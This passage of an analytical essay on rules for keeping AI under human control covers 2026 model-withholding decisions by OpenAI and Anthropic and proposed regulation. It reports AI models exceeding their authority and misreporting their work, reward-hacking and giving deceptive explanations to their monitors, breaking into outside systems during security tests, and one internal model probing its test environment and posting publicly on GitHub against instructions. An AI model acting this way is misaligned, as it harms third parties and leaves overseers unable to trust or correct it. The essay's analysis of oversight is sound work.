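China's rules have the most sweeping wording on human control but the weakest consequences. A government advisory committee's 2021 ethical norms call for AI to remain under human control always and for people to be able to halt a system at any time. The norms imply a duty to withhold a system that people cannot control, but they don't state it and aren't binding law. China's 2023 measures on generative AI are binding, and they require providers who discover illegal content to stop generating it and to correct the model, for example by further training. A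 provider can do this without showing that people control the system as a whole.

### Models that developers held back in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, two of the largest AI developers held back models for different reasons, before any of these laws required it. Only one of the decisions was clearly about control.

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had failed internal safety tests, according to the AFP report in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The Citizen quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it reported its work to users.

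These faults match the two conditions in the ISO/IEC definition of controllability quite closely. An agent that exceeds its authority isn't carrying out its controller's instructions, and one that misreports its work isn't presenting its true state, which also makes it harder to notice when it has exceeded its authority. Jain gave no figures in that statement, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI had set the pass mark beforehand. But the company followed the rule by testing a version, finding the control inadequate and not releasing it.

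Anthropic's announcement of 30 November combined several motives. Scripps News carried a CNN report that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports more specifically that Anthropic was holding back some models until it had better systems for detecting and preventing misuse. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* also gives misuse as the reason. A model that follows a criminal's instructions is still under human control, so the seventh Algo.Rule doesn't address misuse, although the risk of misuse may be an excellent reason not to release a model.

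The company also delayed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Only the second aim concerns control of the model itself. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, adds that no particular incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

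A few days earlier, on 24 November, the news site Axios had described a wider dispute inside both companies. According to Yeni Şafak, more than two dozen sources spoke of unreleased models that many employees thought were too powerful to release safely. They worried about control because reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat for its reward and get round safeguards, and because the most advanced models were reportedly giving deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that some sources described tests in which the systems were difficult or at times impossible to control.

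If that is accurate, it is more serious than Astra's failure, because an overseer who relies on a system's own account of its reasoning has no independent way to check it. But the sources were anonymous, the report includes no failure rates, and the employees disagreed about whether the problem could be fixed. The options under discussion included keeping the models for internal use, offering them in limited form, and stopping further training, but neither company had formally decided on any of them.

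These accounts concern what reinforcement learning does to a model in training, before release. None describes a model whose weights keep changing while customers use it. As far as the public evidence shows, the companies withheld fixed versions, so their decisions are precedents for withholding an uncontrollable system rather than a self-learning one.

At these companies, each model helps to build the next, so the company itself is part of the learning loop. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, as WSOC-TV reports. Anthropic responded by trying out a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. During the wait, nobody may use the model for research to make later models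 more capable. This gives human researchers time to examine the new model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

This resembles the benefits office's parallel running, and again it is unclear whether people can finish their tests in the time. Two weeks may be enough to run thousands of artificial tasks, which developers can generate at will, but testing for that long is unlikely to reveal a fault that appears only after months of ordinary work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days.

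### Use inside the company

A company that withholds a model from the public may still use it to write code, run experiments or train other models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the incidents of 2026 support this. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' systems. Most of these break-ins happened during the AI companies' own security tests, so the people harmed were not customers and had not agreed to take part.

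A smaller incident shows how work on an internal task can become public. Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026) describes an OpenAI report about an internal model built for long tasks. The model was told to share its results on the company's messaging system, but it spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its test environment and then posted a proposed change publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

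The developer should apply the same steps to internal use as to any other use: what the model can reach, how long people have before an error does damage, who watches, what they catch, and how they stop it. Some internal uses will pass when public release would not. For example, researchers can study a model on an isolated computer, where it has no network access and no power to act, a barrier that would not exist after public release. A model that writes the code for its own monitoring system lacks that barrier and comes close to being able to change its own limits, which is an absolute failure.

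In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a proposal to restrict access outside the company by offering advanced models through business, scientific and mathematical applications without giving the public their full capabilities. This remedy is the same as the benefits office's ban on flagging shared addresses, and it needs the same evidence that the restriction holds.

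The harder problem is that outsiders cannot check the delay. The critical blog post Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw Anthropic's original training date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. The delay was also not new on 30 November, since Anthropic's share prospectus had disclosed it to investors on 26 October. The writer accepts that the company probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But the writer doubts the 14-day rule, because Anthropic itself decides which research counts as forbidden capabilities work and which counts as permitted safety work.

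Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, agrees that voluntary restraint is not enough. He proposes laws requiring companies to assess risks when they start training or using a frontier model internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and Mynavi News reports that the authorities could block internal training and use as well as release. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees.

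The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports these proposals but doubts they would be effective. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. Evaluators already inside the laboratories apparently don't have the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. The lack of access seems to me the more important objection, because a regulator who reads a bad report closely can at least see that it's inadequate, but an evaluator can't report on records she hasn't seen.

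Companies can also rewrite their own commitments. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its next level of safeguards before reaching the current one. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argues that the company released Claude 4 Opus in May 2025 without fully defining that next level. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the 2023 text with a later policy and published the changes, and that the later policy did define capability thresholds for the next level. Even if the new policy was better, Anthropic changed a rule that it was supposed to follow. For this reason, the training team at the benefits office can't lower its own pass mark.

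### When a competitor releases anyway

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic finished training its first Claude model and decided not to release it, because Amodei feared starting a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision cost the company billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine that the decision was probably right but "not totally clear-cut".

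This is the standard example of why withholding may be futile. One company's restraint didn't prevent a race, but a few months' delay may still be worth having if people use the time to prepare. The benefits office doesn't face this problem, because no rival office will flag its applicants if it decides not to. The same is true of most public bodies and many hospitals. The argument from competition applies to developers, so organisations that only use AI should be suspicious when their suppliers make it.

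Amodei uses the argument to oppose a complete halt, which he calls infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and people would lose its benefits. He believes that companies can build it safely and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In the Associated Press report, he estimated that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and at most six to twelve months ahead of China. By that estimate, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China, so companies could accept such a delay once or twice but not indefinitely.

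thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than that. He also notes that the point about China counts only against a pause that China doesn't join, and asks Amodei to state whether he would want a pause that included everyone. The two men seem to disagree mainly about whether careful companies can make the risk small. thezvi doesn't see why Amodei is confident that they can, or that Anthropic would notice if they couldn't.

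Amodei's alternative to stopping is a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices spread because employees and customers reward them. He says he asked new recruits to tell the firms they had turned down which practice had attracted them, and those firms then took an interest in it. Practices that help with recruitment could plausibly spread this way. Withholding a profitable model is less likely to, though the financial penalty isn't always large. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day it announced the delay. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was a reaction to the announcement.

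OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. On 30 November its leaders proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate, starting with people's ability to monitor what the models do.

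OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the company's chief scientist admits the measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some kinds of improvement. The proposal also names nobody to verify compliance and sets no penalty for a breach. Under Amodei's version, public agencies or licensed testers would have the legal power to block a model. This is closer to what the rule needs, because a company that fears its rivals are cheating has little reason to keep an agreement that nobody enforces.

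The rule's comparison has to be with the best available way of doing the task, which may be a locked model, a narrower tool or a person. Competition also tempts developers to argue that their model qualifies because a rival is already selling something worse. If every firm argued this way, all of them could end up releasing systems that nobody controls. A rival's release of a dangerous system may change how much good a company does by holding back its own, but it doesn't make the company's system any easier to control.
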